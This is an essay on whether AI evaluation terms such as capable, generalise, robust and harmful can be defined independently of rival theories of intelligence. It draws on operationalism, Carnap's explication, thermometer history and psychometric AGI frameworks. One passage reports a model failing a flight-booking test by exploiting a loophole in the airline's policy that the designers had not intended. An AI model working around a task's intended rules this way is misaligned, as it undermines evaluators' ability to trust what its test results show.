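# Whether AI capability and harm terms can be defined independently of contested theories of intelligence

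## Four evaluation terms and the dispute they may depend on

AI evaluation means testing AI systems to find out what they can do and what could go wrong when people use them. Companies test their systems before release, and governments, independent testers and academics run their own tests. They report that a system is capable of something, that its performance generalises, or that it is robust or harmful. Because they disagree about what intelligence is, it is unclear whether these four everyday words can mean the same thing to all of them, or whether each reader interprets the words using a theory that others reject.

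### One score and four claims

Suppose a tester gives a language model 100 mathematics questions and it gets 80 right. A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict the next word, which enables it to answer questions. Strictly, the score shows only that the model produced 80 answers matching the answer key on this occasion, with these questions. Almost everyone infers more than that from such a score.

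The usual next step is to call the model capable at mathematics, which is a claim about what it can do, not only what it did. Kearns (2026) observes in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that users and policymakers care whether a model can do mathematics, because that determines whether it can file their taxes or teach their children. They do not really care how it performs on any particular test, and the score alone does not show whether it has the broader ability. Burden (2024) points out in *Evaluating AI Evaluation* that a system that scores 80% is probably better than one that scores 50%, but neither is any good if the questions were trivially easy. Burden would rather have evaluators report something about the system itself. For a test made of mazes, that might be the size of the largest maze the system can reliably solve. Adding fifty easy mazes to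 the test would raise the success rate without changing that size.

Someone may also claim that the model will generalise, meaning here that it will do about as well on mathematics problems that are new to it. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the wider population of similar questions. If the 100 questions are a random draw from that population, the ordinary calculation (the standard deviation of the results divided by the square root of the number of questions) gives a standard error of about 4 percentage points, so a 95% confidence interval for generalized accuracy runs from roughly 72% to 88%. A clear difference between two models on the test can therefore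 leave it unclear whether their generalized accuracy differs.

Much also depends on what "similar" means. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 published tests for language models, gives the example of the AIME, an American mathematics competition that students sit without a calculator. Its setters choose numbers that keep the arithmetic manageable, so a model's score would be a poor guide to its performance on the same kind of problem with large, unwieldy numbers.

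The claim that the model is robust to rewording concerns the original 100 questions, put differently. Would it still get 80 if the tester changed "Mary" to "Fatima", or swapped two sentences around? Kearns cites several studies from 2024 and 2025 in which paraphrases, or new names in arithmetic problems, shifted scores drastically. Newer models have since replaced the ones in those studies, so the size of the effect may have changed, but the test with 80 right answers could not have revealed it either way, since it put each question in only one wording. To make the claim precise, somebody has to say which rewordings count and how large a drop is acceptable. (Changing the numbers in a problem is an awkward case. It could pass for a rewording or for a new problem.)

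The claim that the model could do harm in the wrong hands goes beyond the test, which involved no users. To get from 80 right answers to a harm, one has to name a user, what the user wants to do and who would end up worse off, and then ask whether the user would have managed it without the model. Researchers approach that last question through human uplift studies. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, describes these as measuring whether an AI system improves people's ability to carry out a task relative to a status quo such as an internet search. A fraudster who already has a spreadsheet, for example, may gain nothing from a model that is right four times in five. The claim also depends on a judgement about which outcomes are bad, which a mathematics test cannot provide.

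### What an evaluation consists of

A reader would want to know how the evaluation produced the score of 80 before weighing any of these claims. An evaluation consists of tasks, the conditions under which a system attempts them, the software that connects the system to the tasks, a scoring rule, and a score.

Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines a task as a single test with defined inputs and success criteria. In the invented example, each question is a task, and success means that the final number matches the key. Success is harder to check for an agent, which is a model that takes actions through software over many steps. A flight-booking agent may report that it has booked the flight, but the grader has to check the database to see whether a reservation exists.

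Conditions include how long the model may work on a question, whether it has a calculator and how many attempts it gets. The effect of allowing more attempts depends on the scoring rule. Suppose a model solves a problem on 75% of its attempts, each independent of the others, and gets three attempts. It has a 98% chance of passing if one success is enough, but a 42% chance if all three must succeed. Anthropic regards both rules as useful, the lenient one for tools where a single good answer will do and the strict one for products whose customers expect reliable behaviour every time.

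Scoring rules can also give misleading results. Bean and colleagues found that 81.3% of the tests they reviewed relied at least partly on exact matching, under which a model that writes "one half" may lose the mark because the key has "0.5". Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking task because it had found a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the customer a better result than the solution the test's designers had in mind. That failure may not show a lack of capability.

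The harness is the software that gives a model its tools, memory and instructions during a test, and it can greatly affect the model's score. ARC Prize uses a deliberately plain harness to test models on ARC-AGI-3, its set of small puzzle games whose rules and goals the player has to work out. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that this harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest part of the record once it grew too long. When OpenAI engineers switched on one setting that kept the reasoning and another that summarised the older material, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

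OpenAI had an obvious interest in that result, but ARC Prize later found a still larger effect with a newer model. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra at its "high" reasoning setting scored 54.8% with the plain harness and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's own features for managing memory. (Its best score with the plain harness at any setting was 62.7%.) ARC Prize publishes both figures, using the first to compare models under identical minimal conditions and the second to show how well a model does with the tools its developer designed for it. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* recounts that a widely repeated comparison, which TNW had also printed, set Astra's 99.9% with OpenAI's harness against GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% with the plain one.

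Elicitation is the prompting, tools, training or computing budget that evaluators use to bring out what a system can do. Choosing a better harness is one form of it. Another is telling the model to write out its working, if a tester finds that this improves its results. With too little elicitation, testers underestimate the model. They can also overestimate it by adjusting the instructions until they suit the particular questions in the test. The International Network therefore advises evaluators to adjust their instructions on one part of the questions, typically 70–80%, and to take the reported score from the rest. With only 100 questions, that leaves 20 to 30 for the score.

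### Benchmarks and the things they stand for

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that people use to compare systems. (The International Network calls a single set of tests an "evaluation" and notes that others use that word only for the whole activity of testing.) A well-known benchmark is GSM8K, a collection of school math word problems for which the model must produce the right final answer.

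Few people care about those problems for their own sake. Bean and colleagues describe GSM8K as a measure of "multi-step mathematical reasoning". Such reasoning is a construct, a property that a test should measure but that nobody observes directly. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading the score as a measure of the construct. Burden illustrates its absence with a dog that takes an intelligence test for humans. The dog scores zero, at least partly because it cannot read, and the score is useless as a measure of its intelligence, however well the test works on people.

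The problem is milder for GSM8K. A model has to read the problem, reason about it and do the arithmetic, so a low score could come from a weakness in any of these. A high score could come partly from training data that included the problems, and Bean and colleagues cite large drops in scores on newly written questions of the same kind as a likely sign of this. They judge the benchmark generally valid for school mathematics, but are less comfortable with using it to measure logical reasoning in general.

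One response to such worries is to use an operational definition, which defines a term by the procedure for measuring it. A tester could stipulate that "capable at school mathematics" means "gets at least 80 of these 100 questions right at the first attempt, without a calculator". Anyone could then check whether a model is capable in this sense. But the stipulation gives a sceptic no reason to think that the sense is worth having, or that it has much to do with mathematics as people ordinarily understand it. Philosophers of science have long disputed whether a definition of this type can be all there is to a term's meaning. The view that it can is called operationalism.

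Many tests do come with a definition. Bean and colleagues found one in 78.2% of the articles they reviewed, but they classed 47.8% of those definitions as contested, giving "harmlessness" as one example of a contested notion. These figures depend on the reviewers' judgement, and when two reviewers read the same 46 papers, their agreement across the questionnaire was moderate (0.524, where 1 is perfect). Still, the finding suggests that disagreement over definitions is a bigger problem than a lack of them.

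### Where the dispute about intelligence comes in

Researchers hold rival accounts of intelligence. ARC Prize, for instance, emphasizes learning. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Others focus on the range of tasks a system already does well, or on how it arrives at its answers. Someone who thinks mainly about learning may want to know how much practice went into the 80 correct answers, while someone who thinks mainly about useful performance may consider the practice irrelevant.

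This disagreement may affect the evaluation terms themselves. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability*, argue that anyone who infers capability from a score relies on some theory of what capability is, usually without stating it. Even if they are right, the theory need not be about intelligence. Most of the theories they discuss are statistical models from human testing. In the simplest, ability is a person's average score across the questions, give or take random error. Two people might accept that model for a mathematics test and still disagree about what intelligence is. But a person who thinks that real ability shows only on unfamiliar problems has a reason to reject the average, and in that case the dispute about intelligence affects how capability should be measured.

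People have to use these terms before the dispute is settled. Laws and company safety policies impose duties based on what a system can do or the harm it could cause, and the officials, engineers and outside testers who apply them do not share a theory of intelligence. The International Network notes that the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice requires model evaluations to demonstrate external validity, meaning that results obtained under test conditions hold in the real world. Two assessors who mean different things by "generalise" could reach opposite verdicts from the same test results. Scientists face a similar problem. ARC Prize called Astra's results "meaningful progress towards generalization" while declining to call the model AGI, and readers need to know what the quoted phrase commits ARC Prize to.

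Official vocabulary is not yet settled. With *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* in January 2026, NIST asked the public which common terms the field should standardise, and in August it was inviting comments on the definitions of "testing" and "evaluation". The International Network's guidance covers how to choose and run tests, but not how to interpret the results.

Whether people can share the four terms is a narrower question than what intelligence is, and answering it would not show whether any current system is intelligent. Two researchers could agree on what makes a system robust, test one together and accept the result, yet still disagree about whether it understands anything. They could also agree that no existing system is intelligent but disagree about whether a particular one is capable of breaking into a bank's computers, because one researcher counts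 only what it did in the test and the other counts what it might do with a better harness.

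## What a theory-neutral definition would have to be

A definition is theory-neutral when people who hold rival theories can use it with the same meaning. That could mean at least four things, some much harder to achieve than others, and people who have different ones in mind can easily argue without addressing each other's claims.

### Four senses of neutrality

In its most demanding sense, neutrality means freedom from all theory, and probably nothing is neutral in that sense. Even measuring a house with a rod depends on theory. In *The Logic of Modern Physics*, the physicist Percy Bridgman (1927) listed some precautions that a careful measurer would take, including keeping the rod at its standard temperature, correcting for the way gravity distorts it when it stands upright, and checking that it is not a magnet. People know to do these things because they know some physics. Counting a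 model's right answers also depends on theory, since the tester needs arithmetic to write the answer key.

A definition might instead be free only of the theories in dispute. Suppose one researcher thinks intelligence is efficient learning and another thinks it is a wide range of useful skills. Both accept probability theory, so both can use it to work out how uncertain a score of 80 out of 100 is. The scoring would no longer be neutral between them if it gave extra marks for questions unlike anything in the training data, because the only reason for the extra marks comes from the first researcher's theory, which the second rejects. This kind of neutrality is always relative to a particular dispute. For example, two statisticians who disagree about what probability is might not agree on how to calculate the uncertainty.

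A definition can also be neutral if both sides already understand the words in it. David Lewis showed how this could work in *How to Define Theoretical Terms* (1970). He separated the new terms that a theory introduces from the old terms, which are any words that people understood before the theory. The old terms do not have to describe observations, and nobody has to be able to analyse them. Lewis writes the whole theory as one sentence, T[t₁, …, tₙ], where the t's are the new terms, and then replaces each new term with a variable, which gives T[x₁, …, xₙ]. The new terms name the things that make this formula true if exactly one set of things does, and otherwise they name nothing.

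Lewis's example of a term that names nothing is "phlogiston", the substance that many eighteenth-century chemists believed burning things gave off. A chemist who thought there was no such substance could still understand the word, because its definition used familiar words such as "burning". Similarly, someone could define a model's "general capability" as the one quantity that makes its scores on many tests rise and fall together. A sceptic could understand this definition and still reply that there is no such quantity, or that there are several.

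Finally, a definition might yield the same verdicts whichever theory is true. Chemists who believed in phlogiston and chemists who did not could weigh a burnt metal and agree that it had gained weight, although they explained the gain differently. Similarly, people with different theories of intelligence can agree on whether a model "got at least 80 of these 100 questions right", but they may disagree on whether it "has more general capability than last year's model", even if they all understand the phrase. An official enforcing a rule about AI systems mostly needs agreement on verdicts, while scientists can often manage with a shared vocabulary, since it at least lets them find out what they disagree about.

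### Defining a term by its measurement

Operationalism holds that a term means no more than the procedure for measuring it. This seems to offer a quick way to get agreement on verdicts, because anyone who carries out the procedure correctly should get the same result, whatever they believe about intelligence.

The view comes mainly from Bridgman, who worked on very high pressures at Harvard. According to Hasok Chang's *Operationalism* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2009), Bridgman produced pressures so extreme that every existing gauge failed, so he had to invent new ways of measuring pressure before he could give a figure for it.

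Bridgman was also impressed by Einstein's treatment of time. Physicists had assumed that two events either happen at the same time or do not, and that this is a fact about the events alone. Einstein asked how an observer could tell. If the events are far apart, one method is to send a flash of light from each and see whether the flashes reach the midpoint together. Observers moving at different speeds can get different results. Bridgman thought physicists would have been ready for this discovery if they had always asked how to measure the things they talked about. He concluded that "we mean by any concept nothing more than a set of operations". On this view, Newton's absolute time, which flows on regardless of any clock, is meaningless because nobody can say how to measure it.

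Similarly, the psychologist Edwin Boring argued in *Intelligence as the Tests Test It* (1923) that measurable intelligence was, to begin with, only the capacity to do well in an intelligence test. He was responding to Americans' alarm over army tests that put the average adult's "mental age" at about fourteen. On this definition, the finding meant that people's scores stopped improving at about that age, though their knowledge and skill could keep growing. He mentioned competent army surgeons who had scored badly.

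Boring meant his line "Intelligence is what the tests test" as a starting point, to be extended as psychologists observed more, and he began extending it in the same article. People who did well on one test tended to do well on others, and he took this as a sign of a common factor, like the power of an engine that can drive many different machines. Green (1992), in *Of Immortal Mythological Beasts*, a history of operationalism in psychology, cautions that Boring and Bridgman advocated significantly different things. An unobserved factor behind the tests is hard to reconcile with the claim that a concept is nothing but a set of operations.

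Boring's definition also assumes that people know which tests are the intelligence tests. A few months earlier, in *The Reliability Of Intelligence Tests*, the journalist Walter Lippmann (1922) had asked readers to imagine a committee devising a test of athletic ability that took no more than an hour. Its members included Tex Rickard, a boxing promoter, and Bernard Darwin, who wrote about golf. They would presumably have chosen different exercises, and defining athletic ability as "what the test tests" would not have helped them decide which to use.

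### Objections to operationalism

If a term's meaning is the procedure used to measure what it names, every change of procedure creates a new concept. Bridgman accepted this, holding that length measured with a rod and length measured with light signals were two concepts and strictly should have two names. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Carl Hempel objected that science would end up with endless concepts of length and temperature, when one of its aims is a simple and unified account of the world.

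Operationalism would have strange consequences for AI testing. OpenAI's engineers nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3 by changing the harness, and the natural interpretation is that the original score understated what the model could do. An operationalist cannot say this, because the two harnesses define two different capabilities and each score accurately measures its own. As the philosopher Donald Gillies pointed out, a strict operationalist has no reason to ask whether a method of measurement is valid, because it is valid by definition. There would therefore be no reason to question the construct validity of an AI test.

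An operationalist also could not explain why two procedures agree. Green reports an objection that L. J. Russell made in 1928, a year after Bridgman's book. If a thermometer in someone's mouth reads 37 and a ruler across the same person's chest also reads 37, nobody thinks the agreement means anything. But if measuring a field with a ruler and measuring it by triangulation are two unrelated procedures, their agreement should not mean anything either. Bridgman answered that agreement, over the range where both methods work, gives a practical reason to keep using one word. That is sensible advice, but it doesn't explain the agreement. Boring did offer an explanation, his common factor, whether or not it was right.

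There is a more technical problem with words such as "soluble" and "fragile", which describe what a thing would do under certain conditions. "Capable" seems to belong with them. Carnap, in *Testability and Meaning* (1936), considered the obvious operational definition, that a thing x is soluble in water if and only if it dissolves whenever it is in water:

Soluble(x) ≡ for every time t, [InWater(x, t) → Dissolves(x, t)]

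In standard logic, an "if … then" statement is false only when the "if" part is true and the "then" part is false. Carnap imagined a wooden match that he had burnt up the day before and had never put in water. The "if" part is false of the match at every moment, so the statement in brackets is always true, and the definition makes the match soluble even though wood is not. Similarly, if a tester defines "capable of booking a flight" as "books the flight whenever someone tests it", a model that its developer deleted before anyone tested it would be capable of booking flights.

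Hempel, in *The Theoretician's Dilemma* (1958), found the same flaw in a definition from animal psychology. Edward Tolman and colleagues had defined a hungry rat as expecting food at a certain place if it will run down the path that points straight at that place when the path it has learned is blocked. By this definition, every rat that has never been near the maze expects food there. One could try to repair the definition by requiring the rat to be in a state that would cause it to take that path, but Hempel thought the idea of causal necessity was not yet clear enough for this to be promising.

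Carnap's own solution was to give up on a complete definition and use what he called a reduction sentence:

InWater(x, t) → [Soluble(x) ≡ Dissolves(x, t)]

In words, if a thing is in water, then it is soluble if and only if it dissolves. This sentence is also true of the burnt match, but it no longer settles whether the match is soluble. However, it gives "soluble" only a partial meaning, which covers things that someone has put in water. More reduction sentences can extend the meaning to other cases, but they can also imply predictions. Suppose a tester stipulates that passing a written exam shows a model is capable of bookkeeping, and that failing with real accounts shows it is not. Together these rules imply that no model will pass the exam and fail with real accounts. That could easily be false, so the tester has made an empirical claim as well as deciding how to use a word.

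Bridgman admitted in 1938 that equating meanings with operations was "obviously going too far when taken out of context". Even the behaviourist B. F. Skinner wrote in *The Operational Analysis of Psychological Terms* that the claim could not be taken literally. Later psychologists kept operational definitions as tools they could revise as they learned more. This more modest use survives the objections above, but it requires something besides the procedure to guide the revisions.

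### Theory in the observations

Some philosophers have doubted that people with rival theories observe the same things. N. R. Hanson, in *Patterns of Discovery* (1958), imagined the astronomers Tycho Brahe and Johannes Kepler watching the dawn together. Tycho, who believes the Sun goes round the Earth, sees the Sun rising. Kepler, who believes the Earth turns, sees the horizon dropping away from a stationary Sun. Thomas Kuhn argued in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) that Lavoisier saw oxygen where Joseph Priestley had seen air without its phlogiston. Philosophers call such observations theory-laden. Two people reading a language model's written working could differ in a similar way if one sees reasoning and the other sees an imitation of it.

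The usual reply is that an observation can depend on some theory without depending on the theory under test. For example, Tycho and Kepler could agree on the angle between the Sun and the horizon half an hour after dawn. They would need some geometry and trust in their instruments, but they wouldn't need to agree on whether the Earth moves. Lutz's *The Received View and Its Images* explains that Hans Reichenbach suggested calling words "direct terms" when their meaning is not under investigation in the analysis at hand. The same word can be a direct term in one inquiry and need analysis in another.

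This reply fails if the observation depends on the disputed theory. Bridgman discussed a case from general relativity, which predicts that light from a heavy body such as the Sun will be slightly reddened. The prediction treats a vibrating atom as a clock. If physicists found the shift, it would be unclear whether they had confirmed relativity, shown that atoms are clocks, or only found some connection between atoms and the rest of nature. If the dispute is about whether language models can reason, an AI tester could face the same problem after asking one model to grade the quality of another's reasoning. Checking final answers against a key avoids this circularity, but it doesn't address whether the model can reason.

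### How people built thermometers without a theory of heat

People had useful thermometers long before they had an agreed theory of heat. In *Inventing Temperature* (2004), Chang asks how they could have known that the thermometers were right. At first they checked them against touch. The liquid rose near things that felt hot and fell near things that felt cold, so it seemed a fair guide. Later they began to trust the thermometer over touch, because lukewarm water feels warm to a hand that has been in cold water and cool to one that has been in hot water, while the thermometer gives a single reading.

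To put numbers on the tube, early thermometer makers needed fixed points, which are events that always happen at the same temperature. But nobody could check that boiling was such an event without already having a thermometer. So they assumed it was, built thermometers on that assumption, and used them to discover that water's boiling temperature varied somewhat with the air pressure and even with the vessel. In 1777 a Royal Society committee recommended using the steam above the water instead, at a stated pressure.

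Mercury and alcohol thermometers that agreed at both fixed points could still differ by several degrees in between, and finding out which liquid expanded evenly would have required already knowing the true temperature. In the 1840s the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault avoided this problem by testing only whether thermometers of the same type agreed with one another. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass did not agree well at high temperatures. Air thermometers did much better, so he preferred them, and he needed no theory of heat to decide. Chang calls the whole process epistemic iteration. People use an imperfect standard to build a better one, which can then correct the original.

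Sometimes they had to extend the scale to temperatures at which no existing thermometer worked. Chang's encyclopedia entry describes the case of Josiah Wedgwood, an eighteenth-century English potter whose kilns were hot enough to vaporise mercury and melt glass. Wedgwood noticed that clay shrinks at such temperatures, and he based a new scale on the amount of shrinkage. It began at red heat and did not overlap with the mercury scale. Bridgman would have counted this as a new concept, but Wedgwood and his readers wanted to know what his numbers were in Fahrenheit. He worked out a conversion using the expansion of silver, over a range that overlapped with both scales, and arrived at 21,877°F for his air furnace.

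That figure was far too high, and the chemist John Frederic Daniell showed without a better thermometer that some of Wedgwood's other results were also wrong. Anyone who worked with silver crucibles knew that silver melts soon after it turns bright red, without much more fuel or air, so its melting point could not be four and a half times as high as red heat, as Wedgwood's results implied. Chang argues that everyday knowledge like this gave "temperature" a continuous meaning when neither a shared instrument nor an established theory did. People also knew, for example, that more fuel makes a thing hotter and that hot things cool when left alone.

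Some of this carries over to AI. Testers can start from rough judgements that nearly everyone shares, for example that a model which solves competition problems is better at mathematics than one which cannot add, and correct them later. They can also use Regnault's check. If two versions of a test, written to the same specification, rank the same models very differently, testers can tell that something is wrong with the test without a theory of intelligence. They can also argue as Daniell did, and doubt a test that ranks a model above professional accountants if the model cannot fill in a simple tax return.

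Other parts of the temperature analogy do not carry over. Choosing steam as a standard does not change its temperature, but test questions end up in training data, and for that reason alone a question that was hard for models one year may be easy the next. Heat also passes between objects until they reach the same temperature, so people can physically compare any two objects. There is no similar procedure for comparing two models, one of which may be better at chess and the other at law. Lippmann made much the same complaint about intelligence tests in *The Mystery Of The "A" Men*. He wrote that people had learned to isolate length and weight, whether in soldiers, bricks or molecules, but that intelligence tests were a different sort of measure.

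Perhaps the largest difference between measuring temperature and measuring AI capability is that the corrections to temperature measurements converged, and physicists eventually found a single quantity that explained why. People improving AI tests in the same patient way may find one quantity behind "capability", several, or an assortment of skills with little in common.

### Explication

By the end of that story, "temperature" no longer meant quite what people had once meant by "hot". Carnap thought that scientists should often make such changes deliberately, replacing a vague everyday concept with a more exact one for some scientific purpose. He called this explication. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, sets out Carnap's view that we can sensibly ask whether an explication is satisfactory, or more satisfactory than another, but not whether it is correct.

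Carnap gave four criteria for a concept that replaces an older one. The new concept should be similar enough to the old one to replace it in most cases, though large differences are acceptable. Its rules of use should be exact. It should be fruitful, which for Carnap meant useful for stating many general laws. And it should be as simple as the other three criteria allow. His example was "fish". The old word covered whales and seals, and zoologists replaced it with a narrower concept that excludes them. They accepted the loss of similarity because they could make many more general statements about the remaining animals. Chen gives the example of defining intelligence as the time someone takes to run 100 metres, which is exact but fails on similarity because it has nothing to do with what people mean by the word.

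The stipulation that "capable at school mathematics" means getting at least 80 of the 100 questions right is exact, simple and somewhat similar to ordinary usage. It is less fruitful if the score predicts little about how the model handles other mathematics. Carnap's criteria therefore allow us to criticise an operational definition without claiming that it is false, which operationalism could not.

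They also allow that one word may stand for two concepts, as Carnap thought "probability" did. Some scholars used it for the degree to which evidence confirms a hypothesis and others for how often something happens in the long run, and each group criticised the other's definitions as though both were defining the same thing. Carnap gave each concept its own name. The dispute over whether "capable" covers only what a system did in the test might also be resolved by using two names.

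Explication makes neutrality easier in one respect, because people with rival theories can agree that a concept suits a purpose. But they may not agree on the purpose. Fruitfulness is the criterion most likely to divide them, because a researcher who studies learning and one who studies the economic value of AI will want to state different laws. Chen uses the four criteria to compare six definitions of intelligence and finds the one based on prediction best, but someone interested in other laws need not accept that result.

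### An argument that no evaluation term is neutral

The considerations so far suggest an argument against neutrality, with three premises:

1. Every evaluation term needs a choice of tasks, conditions and a success criterion.
2. Those choices need a justification that identifies what the test measures.
3. Only a theory of intelligence can supply that justification.

If all three are true, no evaluation term is neutral between theories of intelligence.

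The first premise is hard to deny, because claims about robustness and harm need such choices as much as claims about capability do. A strict operationalist would deny the second premise and say that testers may stipulate these choices. But the operationalist could then never say that a harness had understated a model's capability, or that a test was bad. Jo and Wilson's claim about theories of capability is close to the second premise. The third premise goes further by requiring a theory of intelligence.

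Even if the argument succeeds, it shows only that the terms depend on the disputed theories. People could still define them in words that all sides understand, as Lewis proposed. People who hold rival theories might also reach the same verdicts, since their theories could support using the same tasks for different reasons. An inspector might not care which reasons were right, at least until the theories led to different verdicts on a new kind of system.

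The third premise is the easiest to doubt. If the navy asked Lippmann's committee to select divers, the committee could test swimming and breath-holding without a theory of athletic ability. Perhaps an AI system's intended use can settle the choice of tasks in the same way. A tax office could test a model on tax returns. This works less well for a general-purpose model, whose developer does not know how customers will use it.

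Justification might also come from a theory of tasks, an account of what makes some tasks harder than others. Burden's proposal to report the largest maze a system can reliably solve assumes that larger mazes are generally harder, but seems to require no view about minds. It is less clear what the equivalent of size would be for writing a good legal argument.

Legislators can also make the choice by writing into a statute which tests count and what result triggers a duty. That would give inspectors a common rule, but the legislators would still need a reason for picking those tests.

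Testers could instead measure outcomes, such as whether people who use the system finish more work, make fewer mistakes or cause more damage than people who do not. Observing these outcomes may not require a theory of intelligence. But someone still has to decide which outcomes matter and whether results from one group of users apply to another.

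## Rival accounts of intelligence and how each reads a test score

If only a theory of intelligence can justify a choice of tests, people who hold different theories should disagree about what the same results mean. In an invented case, system A trains on 1,000 examples and then scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 out of 1 on three tasks, while system B trains on 10 examples and scores 0.6 on each. People with different theories can all accept these figures but may disagree about which system is more capable.

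A has the higher plain average, 0.70 to 0.60, but B has the higher harmonic mean, which gives low scores more influence. The harmonic mean is the number of tasks divided by the sum of 1/score for each task, so A gets 3 ÷ (1/0.9 + 1/0.9 + 1/0.3) ≈ 0.54 and B gets 0.60. B also gained more skill per practice example. If both systems started from zero, B gained 0.06 per example and A gained 0.0007.

### A structure of human abilities

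The psychometric account of intelligence comes from testing people. Boring saw a common factor behind the correlations between mental tests, but some tests correlate more strongly than others. Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory explains this pattern with a hierarchy of abilities. The hierarchy has many narrow abilities, such as induction, at the bottom, a few broad abilities, such as reasoning and memory, in the middle, and a single general factor at the top. Psychologists built the theory with factor analysis, a statistical method for identifying a small number of unobserved quantities behind the correlations among many test scores.

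Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, apply the theory to machines. They define AGI as an AI that at least matches a well-educated adult in the range and level of its cognitive skills. They divide these skills into ten domains, largely following CHC theory, and give each domain 10% of the total. They reported these scores for two OpenAI models, both of which newer models have since overtaken:

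| Domain (maximum 10%) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **AGI score** | **27%** | **57%** |

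On this account, a system is capable at reasoning if it can do the tasks that psychologists use to isolate reasoning in people, or close adaptations of them. The 80 correct mathematics answers would count towards one of ten domains.

Hendrycks and colleagues weight the domains equally and add up the scores, so A scores higher than B by their method. They accept that other weights could be reasonable, and they warn that the total can mislead, since a system could score 90% and still be unable to store new memories. They also compare a mind to an engine whose weakest part limits its power. If that comparison is right, adding up the domain scores seems a poor way to measure a mind.

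Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, pursues this objection with a family of averages:

M_p = [(1/n) Σ sᵢ^p]^(1/p)

Here the s's are the n domain scores, and p controls how far strength in one domain can make up for weakness in another. A p of 1 gives the plain average, and a p of −1 gives the harmonic mean. GPT-5's harmonic mean is practically zero because it scored nothing for memory storage. Fourati considers that too harsh and prefers to average the results over every p from −1 to 1, which gives GPT-5 24% and GPT-4 7%. By the same method, A would beat B by 0.62 to 0.60.

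CHC theory does not determine which average is right. It describes how abilities vary together among people, and hardly anyone is excellent at mathematics but unable to form memories. Two psychologists could therefore accept the theory and still rank A and B differently.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, proposes scoring AI systems on ten faculties without combining the scores into a total. The faculties are perception, generation (producing speech, text or movement), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking), executive functions (such as planning), problem solving, and social cognition. A system would attempt several unpublished tasks for each faculty. A demographically representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school would attempt the same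 tasks, with the same instructions and tools. The resulting profile would show the percentage of the sample that the system outperforms on each faculty.

Suppose the three invented tasks measured three of these faculties and the median adult scored 0.5 on each. B would be above the median on all three and A on only two. Burnell and colleagues would expect A's weak faculty to make it struggle in at least some real situations, however good its average. Nobody can yet draw up a full profile, though. When Google announced the framework, Burnell and Kelly (2026), in *Measuring progress toward AGI*, invited outside researchers to design tests for the five faculties with the largest gaps in testing: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition.

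### Are the human-based frameworks neutral?

Burnell and colleagues aim to describe what a system can accomplish and leave open how it does so. They do not divide memory into short-term and long-term stores, because those are mechanisms of the human brain that a machine may not have. They ask only how well a system keeps track of information over time. This makes the framework neutral about mechanisms, but not necessarily neutral between theories of intelligence.

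Even neutrality about mechanisms is hard to maintain. Suppose a model can recall last week's conversation only because its software pastes the whole transcript into its input. It seems to pass Burnell and colleagues' test, because it has kept track of the information. Hendrycks and colleagues call this kind of workaround a "capability contortion", in which a very large working memory makes up for missing long-term storage. They take a similar view of models that look facts up because they cannot reliably recall them. Burnell and colleagues also object to search tools in some tests, since a history quiz taken with internet access would test searching instead of memory. But to exclude the tool, a tester has to decide that it matters how the model gets its answer.

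The choice of faculties also reflects a view about what matters. Burnell and colleagues drew their ten from research on people, and they acknowledge that some may be irrelevant to machines. Machines also have abilities that people lack, such as sensing distance with lasers. Someone who defines intelligence as efficient learning would object to listing learning as only one of the ten faculties.

Even if everyone agreed on the functions, a test might measure one thing in people and another in machines. According to *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025), psychologists validate a test on people who should represent those it is meant for. The evidence that a puzzle measures reasoning is therefore evidence about people.

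The technical condition for comparing two groups is measurement invariance, which means that the test items are related to the construct in the same way in both. A common statistical model makes this precise:

Xᵢ = νᵢ + λᵢξ + εᵢ

Xᵢ is a test-taker's score on item i, and ξ is the test-taker's level of the construct. The loading λᵢ is how strongly the item reflects the construct, νᵢ is a baseline that reflects how easy the item is, and εᵢ is noise. If the loadings or baselines differ between people and models, equal scores can reflect different levels of the construct. *Position: Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests* (2025) argues that researchers who have not tested for invariance cannot treat a model's score as equivalent to a person's. One of the weaker versions of invariance requires only the loadings to match.

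Hendrycks and colleagues' examples of working memory tasks include putting the words "Fleep, Zorp, Glim, Chair" in alphabetical order. A person who hears the words once has to remember them while sorting, but a language model has them in its input the whole time, so the item may test little besides sorting in the model. Spelling can pose an extra difficulty for models because they receive text in chunks that often contain several letters. A model may therefore miscount the letters in a word for a reason that has no parallel in people. Chen points out that the word "memory" is also a problem, because we can add memory to a machine but not to a person.

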